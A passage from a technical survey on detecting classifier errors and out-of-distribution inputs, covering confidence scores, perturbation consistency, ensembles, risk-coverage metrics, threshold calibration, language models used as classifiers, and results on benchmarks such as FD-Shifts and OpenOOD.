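| Score | CIFAR-10 | Retinal scans | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.883 | 0.778 | 0.876 |
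| Logit margin | 0.883 | 0.773 | 0.874 |
| Entropy | 0.873 | 0.782 | 0.870 |
| Energy | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.784 |
| Consistency score | 0.802 | 0.693 | 0.819 |
| Label stability | 0.737 | 0.616 | 0.700 |

MSP, margin and entropy were almost equally good at detecting errors. The energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, comes from OOD detection and did much worse. The scores in the last two rows depend on what happens when the image changes slightly.

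### Consistency when the input changes

A prediction that changes when someone rotates the image by two degrees looks fragile. To test whether this fragility reveals errors, Kalita and Singh made six altered copies of each image: one rotated, one brightened, one with higher contrast, one blurred, one with faint noise and one compressed. *Label stability* is the share of copies that keep the original prediction. *Confidence deviation* is the average change in the highest predicted probability. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation.

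This score did worse on average than MSP in every model family tested. Its AUROC was 0.855 with vision transformers, against 0.891 for MSP, and 0.904 with networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, against 0.920 for MSP. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

Kalita and Singh explain the result with an inequality. Let $\gamma(x)$ be the gap between the two highest logits on the original image, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the logits when the image changes. The prediction can flip only if

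$$\gamma(x) \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

The patch with logits 4, 2 and 1 has a margin of 2. If an alteration lowers the first logit by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.0, which is less than the margin, and the answer stays the same. If both changes are 1.2, the right-hand side is 2.4, which exceeds the margin. The first two logits become 2.8 and 3.2, so the answer flips.

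Whether a prediction flips therefore depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. The original output already contains the margin, so consistency can add information only if logits that start out the same tend to move by different amounts or in different directions for right and wrong answers. To check the amounts, Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and tested whether the size of the movement separated right from wrong answers within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance.

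Averaging confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an input works better than counting how many copies agree on a label, which discards how confident each prediction was. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, mean confidence over the copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP. Across a more varied set of thirteen networks, mean confidence and MSP tied at 0.865, while label agreement reached only 0.742.

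#### Where consistency helps

Heavy noise is an exception, because it can raise confidence in a wrong label. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Checking how blurring changed the prediction worked even better, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that depended on the noise tends to change.

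This is hard to exploit without knowing what kind of shift to expect. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. On noisy images, it improved AUROC over confidence alone by 0.13 when trained on the same kind of noise, but by 0.002 when trained on every family of corruption except noise. The plain consistency score needs no such training, so a system that could recognise noisy images might use that score for them. On blurred images, however, the score did worse than the margin.

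Deliberate attacks are another exception. When an attacker changed pixel values slightly to make a network confident in a wrong answer, MSP separated original from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing, while the consistency score reached 0.83. An attacker who knew about the consistency score and was allowed somewhat larger changes could lower its AUROC to 0.09, but only 6% of those attacks still changed the prediction.

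#### Confident errors and stable errors

In *A³Rank*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about altered copies. They look for errors that have already passed a confidence threshold. In one of their examples, a network labels one dog "cat" with 97.1% confidence and correctly labels another dog with 98.0% confidence. Their method takes the altered copies on which the network gives a different answer and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls short. Its top-ranked inputs contained about 2.6 times as many errors as those of the methods they compared it with, including Gini impurity.

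Kalita and Singh also examined predictions made with at least 90% confidence. Among these, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, the consistency score 0.692 and the margin 0.773. These results are partly compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, because Wei and colleagues used the alterations from the network's own training, measured probabilities as well as flips, and counted errors only at the top of the list. Confident errors are also rare. Kalita and Singh had about 15 among 600 such predictions in each run, so a method can multiply the number found near the top and still miss most of them.

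No check of this kind can find an error if the network gives the same wrong answer on every altered copy of the input. Many errors on the retinal scans are like this. Drusen, small deposits under the retina, appeared in 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans. One network recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network then recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, yet on average its answer stayed the same for 82% of the altered copies.

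For the retinal scans, correcting the probabilities was more useful than detecting the errors. Adjusting the logits for the difference in class frequencies raised the share of drusen scans that the networks recognised from 14% to 53% on average. This requires knowing or estimating the class frequencies in the new data.

### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble consists of several classifiers, usually copies of one network with different random starting weights. Averaging their probabilities gives a new prediction and a new MSP. One can also measure how much the $M$ members disagree, using the *mutual information*:

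$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the members' probabilities $p_m$. Suppose two members both assign equal probabilities to tumour and normal on a blurred patch. On another patch, one member assigns 95% probability to tumour and the other assigns 95% to normal. The average is 0.5 for each label on both patches, but the mutual information is 0 for the first and 0.49 for the second.

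The difference can help in choosing what to label next, since more training data might settle the second patch but not the first. It is less useful for detecting errors. If the averages are right, any answer on either patch will be wrong half the time, but a rule that abstained only on disagreement would still answer on the first. The MSP of the average assigns both patches the same risk.

An ensemble can also miss errors that its members share, and such errors were common among the network variants that Meding and colleagues trained. An ensemble that trains several final layers on the same features needs less compute, but its members have even less room to disagree. Kalita and Singh tried this with five final layers and got an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single one. Separately trained networks would probably help more, but they multiply the compute needed for training and use.

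### Neighbours and second models

All the scores so far use the classifier's outputs, and two inputs with very different features can have the same output. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) call this a structural blind spot of MSP, but they also find that MSP already captures much of what feature-based detectors measure.

The *trust score*, from 2018, compares an input with labelled training examples. After removing outliers from each class, it divides the input's distance to the nearest non-predicted class by its distance to the predicted class. A score below 1 means that the input is closer to another class than to the predicted one. For example, if a classifier calls a patch normal, but the closest normal example is at distance 2 and the closest tumour example is at distance 1, the score is 0.5. Like the scheme of Sun and colleagues, the trust score would probably miss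 the truck without a cabin.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested a simpler distance, from an input's features to the average features of its predicted class. For a CIFAR-10 network with 92.9% accuracy, this distance had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for MSP. Combining MSP with entropy gave 0.924, and adding the distance lowered this to 0.881. The combination learned its weights from 1,000 images, of which only 76 were misclassified, and fitting probabilities well does not guarantee a good ranking. The experiment covers one training run on one dataset, so it is weak evidence about better distances such as the trust score.

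A second model can also learn to predict whether the classifier is right. ConfidNet (2019) keeps the classifier fixed and trains a small network on its features to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the *true* label. If the classifier labels a tumour patch normal with confidence 0.9, its MSP is 0.9 but ConfidNet's target is 0.1. The classifier must be right when the true label's probability exceeds one half, so this target separates right from wrong answers better than MSP can.

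When the classifier is in use, the true label is unknown, so ConfidNet has to use an input's features to recognise when the classifier is likely to be wrong. It needs examples of mistakes to learn from, but a classifier that fits 99.9% of 50,000 training images gets only 50 wrong. Holding some examples back from the classifier's training provides more mistakes, but leaves fewer examples to train the classifier.

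RED, from 2022, learns a correction to the classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP). It sets a target of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, then fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similar examples, to the target minus MSP. If similar inputs had an average MSP of 0.95 but the classifier was right on only 60% of them, the predicted correction would be about −0.35, lowering a score of 0.95 to about 0.60. In regions with few examples, the correction stays near zero, so the score stays close to MSP. This design suits small datasets because the Gaussian process doesn't have to learn from scratch what MSP already provides.

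### Risk and coverage

AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, but someone running a selective classifier needs to know what share of inputs it will answer (*coverage*) and how often those answers will be wrong (*selective risk*).

Suppose a classifier labels ten patches and gets three wrong. In order of confidence, its errors are in fourth, eighth and tenth place. Lowering the threshold one patch at a time gives the risk-coverage curve:

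| Coverage | Latest answer | Errors so far | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 50% | right | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 60% | right | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 70% | right | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 80% | wrong | 2 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| 90% | right | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
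| 100% | wrong | 3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |

The area under this curve, AURC, is the average selective risk. If $R_k$ is the risk on the $k$ most confident answers,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

which is 0.153 here. Even a perfect ranking would not bring it to 0, because the classifier has to make its three errors somewhere. With all three at the end, the AURC would be 0.065. *Excess AURC* subtracts this minimum, leaving 0.088 as the part due to poor ranking.

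AURC heavily penalises errors among the most confident answers. If the fourth and first patches swapped places, so that the most confident answer was wrong, the AURC would rise from 0.153 to 0.337. A single mislabelled image can cause such a jump. In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed the *area under the generalised risk-coverage curve*, or AUGRC, which instead averages the last column of the table, the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly. In the example it is 0.11, and the same swap raises it only to 0.14. Traub and colleagues found that switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

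### How a worse classifier can get a higher AUROC

Suppose a second classifier gives the same ten patches the same confidences but also gets the ninth wrong. It is strictly worse, because it makes all the first classifier's mistakes and one more:

| Measure | Three errors | Four errors | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 40% | Lower |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.88 | Higher |
| Excess AURC | 0.088 | 0.062 | Lower |
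| AURC | 0.153 | 0.174 | Lower |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.13 | Lower |

AUROC improves because the extra error has low confidence and is easy to detect. Excess AURC improves for much the same reason. AURC and AUGRC correctly get worse, because the second classifier makes at least as many errors as the first at every level of coverage.

For a large number of inputs with error rate $e$, AUGRC depends on the ranking and the error rate as follows:

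$$\text{AUGRC} \approx (1-\text{AUROC})\,e\,(1-e) + \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$$

When several scores apply to the same fixed classifier, $e$ is constant, so AUROC and AUGRC always rank them in the same order. AUROC is therefore adequate for comparing MSP with entropy. It can mislead when comparing methods that change the classifier, such as ensembles and special training procedures. Jaeger and colleagues describe a case with ConfidNet where AUROC and AURC disagree.

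### FD-Shifts and later comparisons

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark (2023) to judge the classifier and the score together under realistic conditions. It used six image datasets: the hospital tissue patches from *WILDS*, animal photographs from automatic cameras, everyday objects from ImageNet grouped into broad categories, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Jaeger and colleagues tested inputs ranging from ordinary ID images to entirely new classes. The range included corrupted images and what they call subclass shifts, in which the label still applies but the kind of example is new, such as tissue from an unfamiliar hospital. They compared MSP and entropy with versions based on *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network and repeats the prediction. They also included ConfidNet, a feature distance from OOD detection, and classifiers trained to abstain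 or to report their own confidence. They ran each method on convolutional networks and vision transformers, with AURC as the main measure.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) did best overall. Other methods did better in particular settings, and those designed for OOD detection helped only with some kinds of shift. Some developers had reported that their methods improved on MSP, but usually in a narrower set of tests.

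A few months earlier, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) had reported similar results. It compared nine scores on datasets from six types of medical imaging, without distribution shift, and none consistently beat MSP. Better calibration or OOD detection did not necessarily improve error detection. Calibration may not help because methods such as temperature scaling change the confidence values but have little effect on their order. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, the average AUROC was 0.876 both with and without temperature scaling.

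In 2024, Cattelan and Silva found that maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks errors poorly for many pretrained ImageNet classifiers, even accurate ones. They fixed most of these cases without retraining or a second model by dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size and using the largest result as the confidence score. After that correction, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it performed when allowed to abstain. The weakness therefore lay in how some networks scale their logits.

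Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues returned to medical images in 2026 with *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification under Realistic Distribution Shifts*, a large benchmark posted on medRxiv. According to Kalita and Singh, it found that no single score was best across settings. This supports MSP less strongly than the FD-Shifts result does, but it doesn't identify a replacement. In late 2026, experiments by Kalita and Singh and by Gogulapati still put MSP at or near the top for ordinary in-distribution images, and the main improvement came from averaging over altered copies.

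Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline against which to judge other scores on in-distribution images, and the margin or entropy will usually do about as well. The best choice is less certain under distribution shift. A hospital that can label a few hundred patches from its own slides would learn more by comparing two or three scores on those patches than from any published ranking.

### Choosing a threshold

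Even with a good ranking, one still has to choose a threshold. One could take a labelled calibration set, which must be separate from the training data, and choose the threshold that lets the classifier answer the most inputs while keeping the error rate below 5%. But that threshold may have done well by luck, especially if the set is small.

Gogulapati uses an upper confidence bound instead. For each candidate threshold, one counts the answers above it and the errors among them, then finds the highest true error rate that remains plausible given those counts. If $m$ answers contain no errors and the accepted chance of a false guarantee is $\delta$, this upper bound is

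$$1 - \delta^{1/m}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and a single threshold fixed in advance, 59 answers without an error are enough to guarantee a true error rate of at most 5%. Gogulapati considered 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration-set size and divided $\delta$ equally among them, so each combination needed at least 171 answers without an error.

A small calibration set can make it impossible to guarantee a target error rate. With 250 images, neither the feature distance nor the combination that included it could guarantee an error rate below 5% at any threshold. Entropy could do so with 1,000 images, and the resulting rule answered 84.8% of the 10,000 test images with an error rate of 2.05%. This is well below the target because the bound is conservative.

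Without abstention, the network made 708 errors on those test images. With the rule, it abstained on 1,518 images and avoided about 534 errors, three quarters of the total. It would have classified about 984 of those 1,518 images correctly, and it still made about 174 errors on the remaining images. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how much work a human check takes compared with how much harm a mistake does.

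The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. At a new hospital, both the error rate and the relation between confidence and error can change. A threshold chosen at the three original hospitals therefore carries no guarantee at the fifth, and recalibrating it requires labels from that hospital.

### Language models used as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier when its instructions list the permitted labels, such as "refund", "delivery" and "other" for customer messages. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, so the highest probability among the labels can serve as the MSP, as it does for an image network.

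Training a model to follow instructions can distort these probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before this training, but much less closely afterwards. Poorly calibrated probabilities can still rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (2025), Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh found that wrong answers had lower MSPs than right ones in models that did well on the questions. The MSPs of more accurate models predicted errors better but were no better calibrated.

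Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain when MSP fell below a threshold, which they chose using a few labelled questions. Abstaining improved the models' scores under a rule that penalised wrong answers. A team that uses a language model to sort messages can do the same without access to the model's weights if the provider reveals the probabilities.

MSP is also less useful when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many current models do. If the reasoning ends with "so this is a delivery complaint", the label "delivery" will have a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound, so MSP mostly measures whether the label follows from the text before it. Two alternatives are to ask the model for its confidence in words or to sample several complete answers and count how often each label appears.

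Evidence from 2025 on stated confidence is mixed. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon and colleagues compared six models that reason at length with similar models that do not, and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models were usually overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that longer reasoning made this worse. These findings are compatible, since a model may be better calibrated than its predecessor and still overconfident. Neither result shows how well stated confidence ranks the errors on a particular classification task, and the models tested are now much weaker than the best ones.

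Sampling several answers from a model detects errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model labels a message "refund" in six of ten attempts and "delivery" in four, the agreement of 0.6 is a useful warning. But if the model mislabels a certain kind of message the same way every time, the agreement is 1 and the error looks like a reliable answer. A second model can reveal some of these repeated errors, but not the ones both models make.

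## Detecting inputs from outside the training distribution

A classifier's confidence score compares only the labels it can assign, so the score can be high even when the input's true class isn't among them. Out-of-distribution detectors try to measure how familiar an input is. Most of them reuse the classifier's logits or features. Developers usually set them up with in-distribution data alone, because they rarely know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

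### Scores from the logits

The *maximum logit* and the *energy score* skip the softmax:

$$s_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A low maximum logit or energy score suggests an OOD input, although some papers define energy with the opposite sign. Both scores reflect the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. The patch with logits 4, 2 and 1 has a maximum logit of 4 and an energy score of 4.17. A patch with logits 1, −1 and −2 has the same MSP, 0.84, but its maximum logit is 1 and its energy score is 1.17. If familiar patches nearly always get one large logit, the second patch is more likely to be OOD.

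### Distances between features

Other detectors measure how far an input's features $h$ lie from those of the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* summarises the training data by the mean features $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how features vary within classes:

$$M(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training data vary little. *Relative Mahalanobis distance* then subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, ignoring class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

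$$M_{\text{rel}}(x) = M(x) - (h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h-\mu_0)$$

Suppose a tissue classifier uses two features. Tumour patches have a mean of (3, 0), normal patches have a mean of (−3, 0), and the two classes are equally common. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 4. Across all patches, the mean is (0, 0) and the variances are 10 and 4, because the difference between the class means adds 9 to the variance of the first feature.

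| Patch | Features | Mahalanobis | Distance to all data | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tumour | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| A | (3, 4) | 4 | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| B | (7, 0) | 16 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

For patch A, the Mahalanobis distance is $0^2/1 + 4^2/4 = 4$, and for patch B it is $4^2/1 + 0^2/4 = 16$. Both patches are 4 units from the tumour mean in Euclidean distance, but B deviates in the feature that varies less.

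The relative distance cancels A's deviation completely, so A looks as familiar as the average tumour. This helps if the second feature reflects something irrelevant, such as brightness, but it also means missing a new disease that differs from tumours only in that feature.

The *nearest-neighbour distance* makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It is the distance from the input's features to the $k$-th closest training example:

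$$s_k(x) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Developers usually scale all features to length 1 first. The method needs a stored set of training features to search, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs only the means and one matrix (Yahiaoui, Daniel et al., 2026, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*).

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary and takes the part of the input's features that lies outside them, $r(x)$. The score is

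$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert_2 - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

where $\alpha$ scales the first term to the size of a typical top logit. This amounts to adding a label for "something else" with the logit $\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert_2$. If that logit is 5 and the others are 4, 2 and 1, the extra label gets a probability of 0.70.

### Relative distance as a difficulty score

Relative Mahalanobis distance can also rank labelled examples by difficulty. *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures the distance to the example's own class instead of the nearest class, using features from a large pretrained network. An example is easy if its features are close to the average for its label and far from the average for all images. Unlike the scores that follow a network through training, this one doesn't depend on a training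 run of the classifier under study.

Cui and colleagues ranked the ImageNet validation images in this way and tested a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on them. When the ranking used features from CLIP, the ResNet-34 misclassified close to 90% of the 500 images ranked hardest. Rankings based on features from three other pretrained networks were less accurate at identifying its errors.

Part of that 90% may come from wrong labels. One photograph of an elephant scored −155 with its correct label, "tusker", −112 with "African elephant", 209 with "dugong" and 680 with "airplane". A mislabelled validation image therefore tends to rank as hard, and a classifier's correct answer on it counts as an error.

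### Outlier examples and density models

Developers who have some example outliers can use them in training. *Outlier exposure* adds a second term to the usual training loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\,\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\,\ell(f(x'), u)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $f$ gives the classifier's output, and $u$ assigns equal probability to every label. Training pushes the classifier toward equal probabilities on the outliers, so its MSP should be low on similar inputs later.

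Density models need no classifier. They estimate $p(x)$, the probability density of an input under the ID source, and flag inputs for which it is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), shows with a simple example that a wrong density model can detect OOD inputs better than the true density. A single measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 for ID inputs and mean 2 for OOD inputs, both with standard deviation 1. The true ID density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 ranks inputs by their value, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

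The wrong model does better because detection depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and $p(x)$ is only the denominator. Li and colleagues also found this conflict in practice when their density model of ImageNet features detected OOD images better as they made it less accurate.

Density models can still work well on some data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that a generative detector recognised out-of-distribution (OOD) recordings of brain activity, while maximum softmax probability barely separated them from in-distribution ones. The classifier's accuracy on the OOD recordings fell almost to chance, so flagging them would have prevented many errors.

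### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is the standard benchmark for comparing detectors. Its ImageNet version uses SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD image sets, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD sets. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) ran 18 detectors on several ImageNet classifiers. The table gives AUROC for some of these detectors on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. ASH, in the last row, removes and rescales some of the network's activations before computing a score.

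| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Maximum logit | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| ViM | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
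| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Far-OOD detection works fairly well with a suitable detector, but near-OOD detection is still poor. The best near-OOD scores that Yahiaoui and colleagues list are 0.81 for ResNet-50, using a method called SCALE, and 0.82 for ViT-B/16, using their own method. At these scores, the detector rates a random OOD image as more familiar than a random ID image nearly one time in five. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that to catch 95% of near-OOD images with MSP, an ImageNet classifier would also have to reject 66% of ID images.

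Shin and Kim attribute the gap to how inputs activate features. A far-OOD image largely fails to activate the features typical of its predicted class, while a near-OOD image activates them much as a real member of the class would. They therefore measure how unusual the input is within the few directions most characteristic of the predicted class. Adding this measure to an existing detector improved near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven classifiers. The best near-OOD results were still only a little above 0.8, and some detectors that were already good at far-OOD detection got slightly worse at it.

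Small differences in such tables mean little. Yahiaoui and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 0.71 for the nearest-neighbour detector on ResNet-50, while Shin and Kim report 0.69 for nominally the same test.

### Why no detector leads throughout

ASH is the best detector in the table for ResNet-50 but no better than guessing for ViT-B/16. The Mahalanobis distance shows the opposite pattern. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that such reversals can occur without a change of architecture. It tested 21 detectors on 56 copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different methods. The kind of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of detector and training method explained 21%, far more than the detector or the training method did alone.

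Many detectors did best on the original ResNet-50, probably because their developers had designed and tested them on it. ReAct, for example, clips unusually high activations, so its success depends on how a network's activations are distributed, which newer training methods change. Detectors based on distances or on broader statistics of the features were more stable, though not always the best on any one network.

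Higher accuracy didn't reliably help either. Across the 56 networks, detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. A team that retrains its classifier for higher accuracy should therefore retest its detector.

More specifically, the Mahalanobis distance does poorly on ResNet-50 because of how it weights deviations. In the two-feature example, a deviation in the first feature counted four times as much as an equal one in the second. Real networks have hundreds of features, and the distance gives enormous weight to directions in which the training data hardly vary. If the OOD inputs differ mainly in other directions, that weight adds noise. Scaling the features to length 1, as a variant called MDS++ does, raised near-OOD AUROC on ResNet-50 from 0.55 to 0.75 in Shin and Kim's tests.

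No training objective has proved clearly best for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared cross-entropy training with three alternatives, including one that learns distances between images directly. That method had the best near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, 0.889 against 0.882 for cross-entropy, but on a 200-class version of ImageNet it scored 0.74 against cross-entropy's 0.84.

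### A classifier learns only what separates its own classes

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the underlying problem. They reason that a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs has to learn whatever features separate the two, but nothing in its training requires it to represent what separates either from an airplane. It can therefore classify an airplane as a cat if the two share a feature, although no person would confuse them.

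The features of ID and OOD inputs may therefore coincide. When they do, no distance between features can separate the inputs, and neither can any score based on the logits, because the network computes its logits from the features.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. When they then gave it images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks by detecting only something like an animal. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

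To see how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues used an *oracle*, a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images. No real detector has this advantage. They tested it on held-out images, using four ImageNet networks and three sets of OOD images. On the harder sets, even the oracle couldn't clearly separate ID from OOD. They call its shortfall from an AUROC of 1 an irreducible error, but it is better read as an estimate of that error. A non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't, and a network's earlier layers may retain information that its last layer has lost.

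#### Not knowing which features matter

Even if the features contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs, a detector built from ID data can't identify which directions contain it. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that worked best for a given set of OOD images, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on the others, so developers can't choose them in advance.

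Two later papers support this distinction. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared detectors with a linear classifier trained on OOD examples in 19 settings with text, images and documents. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00, and the detectors usually scored lower. In the hardest case, newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier scored 0.88 and the best detector about 0.60.

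*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, found that in two of its five tasks, the features contained some information about which inputs were OOD, but the detectors mostly missed it. In the other three, even a classifier trained to find that information did no better than chance.

#### Uncertainty about the label

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), energy and similar scores measure how unsure the classifier is about the label, but inputs from the training distribution can also have uncertain labels. Li and colleagues compared ordinary ImageNet images that showed several objects with images of new classes. The AUROC for separating the two groups was only around 0.6, because the classifier was almost as unsure about the multi-object images as about the new classes.

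A classifier can also give a confident answer to an input from a new source. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the logit-based scores failed to flag more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average across 14 networks. On pictures of striped textures, they did about as well as guessing.

Another example is less convincing. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another treated over 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a different dataset, as in-distribution. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have classified many of those pairs correctly. Accepting the correctly classified pairs would be right if the goal is to catch errors.

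Krumpl and colleagues also found that MSP separated OOD images poorly from misclassified ID images in their 56 networks. Its average AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.91 for separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images. For the nearest-neighbour distance, the figures were 0.84 and 0.89. Because MSP gives many ID mistakes scores similar to those of new inputs, it is useful for finding errors but unhelpful for recognising new classes.

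### How far the replies succeed

Training on example outliers, known as outlier exposure, improved the detection of most new classes in experiments by Li and colleagues, but it didn't help with handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%, because the network had learned to be unsure about a wide range of inputs. A hospital that wants its classifier to work with unfamiliar stains might lose more than it gains from this method.

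Adding an explicit "other" label has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Outlier data are therefore most useful when developers can list the unfamiliar inputs that the classifier is likely to receive. A pathology laboratory may well be able to list common diseases that the classifier was not trained to identify, but not a scanner fault that nobody has seen before.

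Larger pretrained models are a stronger reply, because a network trained on very diverse images learns features that its final task doesn't require. Li and colleagues tested a large version of DINOv2, trained on images from across the internet. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult near-OOD set, the oracle's error was still above 5%, and the best real detector did worse. But an error close to 5% would put the oracle's AUROC around 0.95, much better than detectors usually achieve on near-OOD images. So for large models the main obstacle seems to be not knowing which features matter, and a few examples of the relevant OOD inputs could help a great deal.

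Language can supply some of this missing information. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a CLIP-based detector that compares an image with the names of ID classes and with other words. Its AUROC was 0.97 on Textures and 0.84 on NINCO. The NINCO score is good for near-OOD images, but the detector is still far from reliable on them. CLIP has also probably seen many of the supposedly new objects in its own training data.

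The same argument applies to ensembles, because their members disagree about labels. With more in-distribution data, the members tend to agree more, even on inputs from new classes. Li and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a related method, which replaces the single set of weights in a network's last layer with a probability distribution over possible weights. The method became worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as its training set grew.

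Detectors still often work on benchmarks. A far-OOD AUROC of 0.93 would be impossible if classifiers learned nothing about the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes achieve reasonable results, but they show that success depends on which features the classifier happened to learn, so a good score on one kind of OOD data is weak evidence about another.

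The number of classes probably matters here. An ImageNet network has to tell apart a thousand kinds of object, which requires many different features. The network that confused dogs with cats had three classes, only one of them an animal. A tissue classifier with the labels "tumour" and "normal" is closer to the three-class network, so its developers should be more cautious than the ImageNet results suggest.

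### What learnability theory guarantees

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask when any method at all could be certain to work. A learning algorithm receives examples from the ID source only and must decide which inputs to accept. If a share $\alpha$ of future inputs is OOD, its risk is
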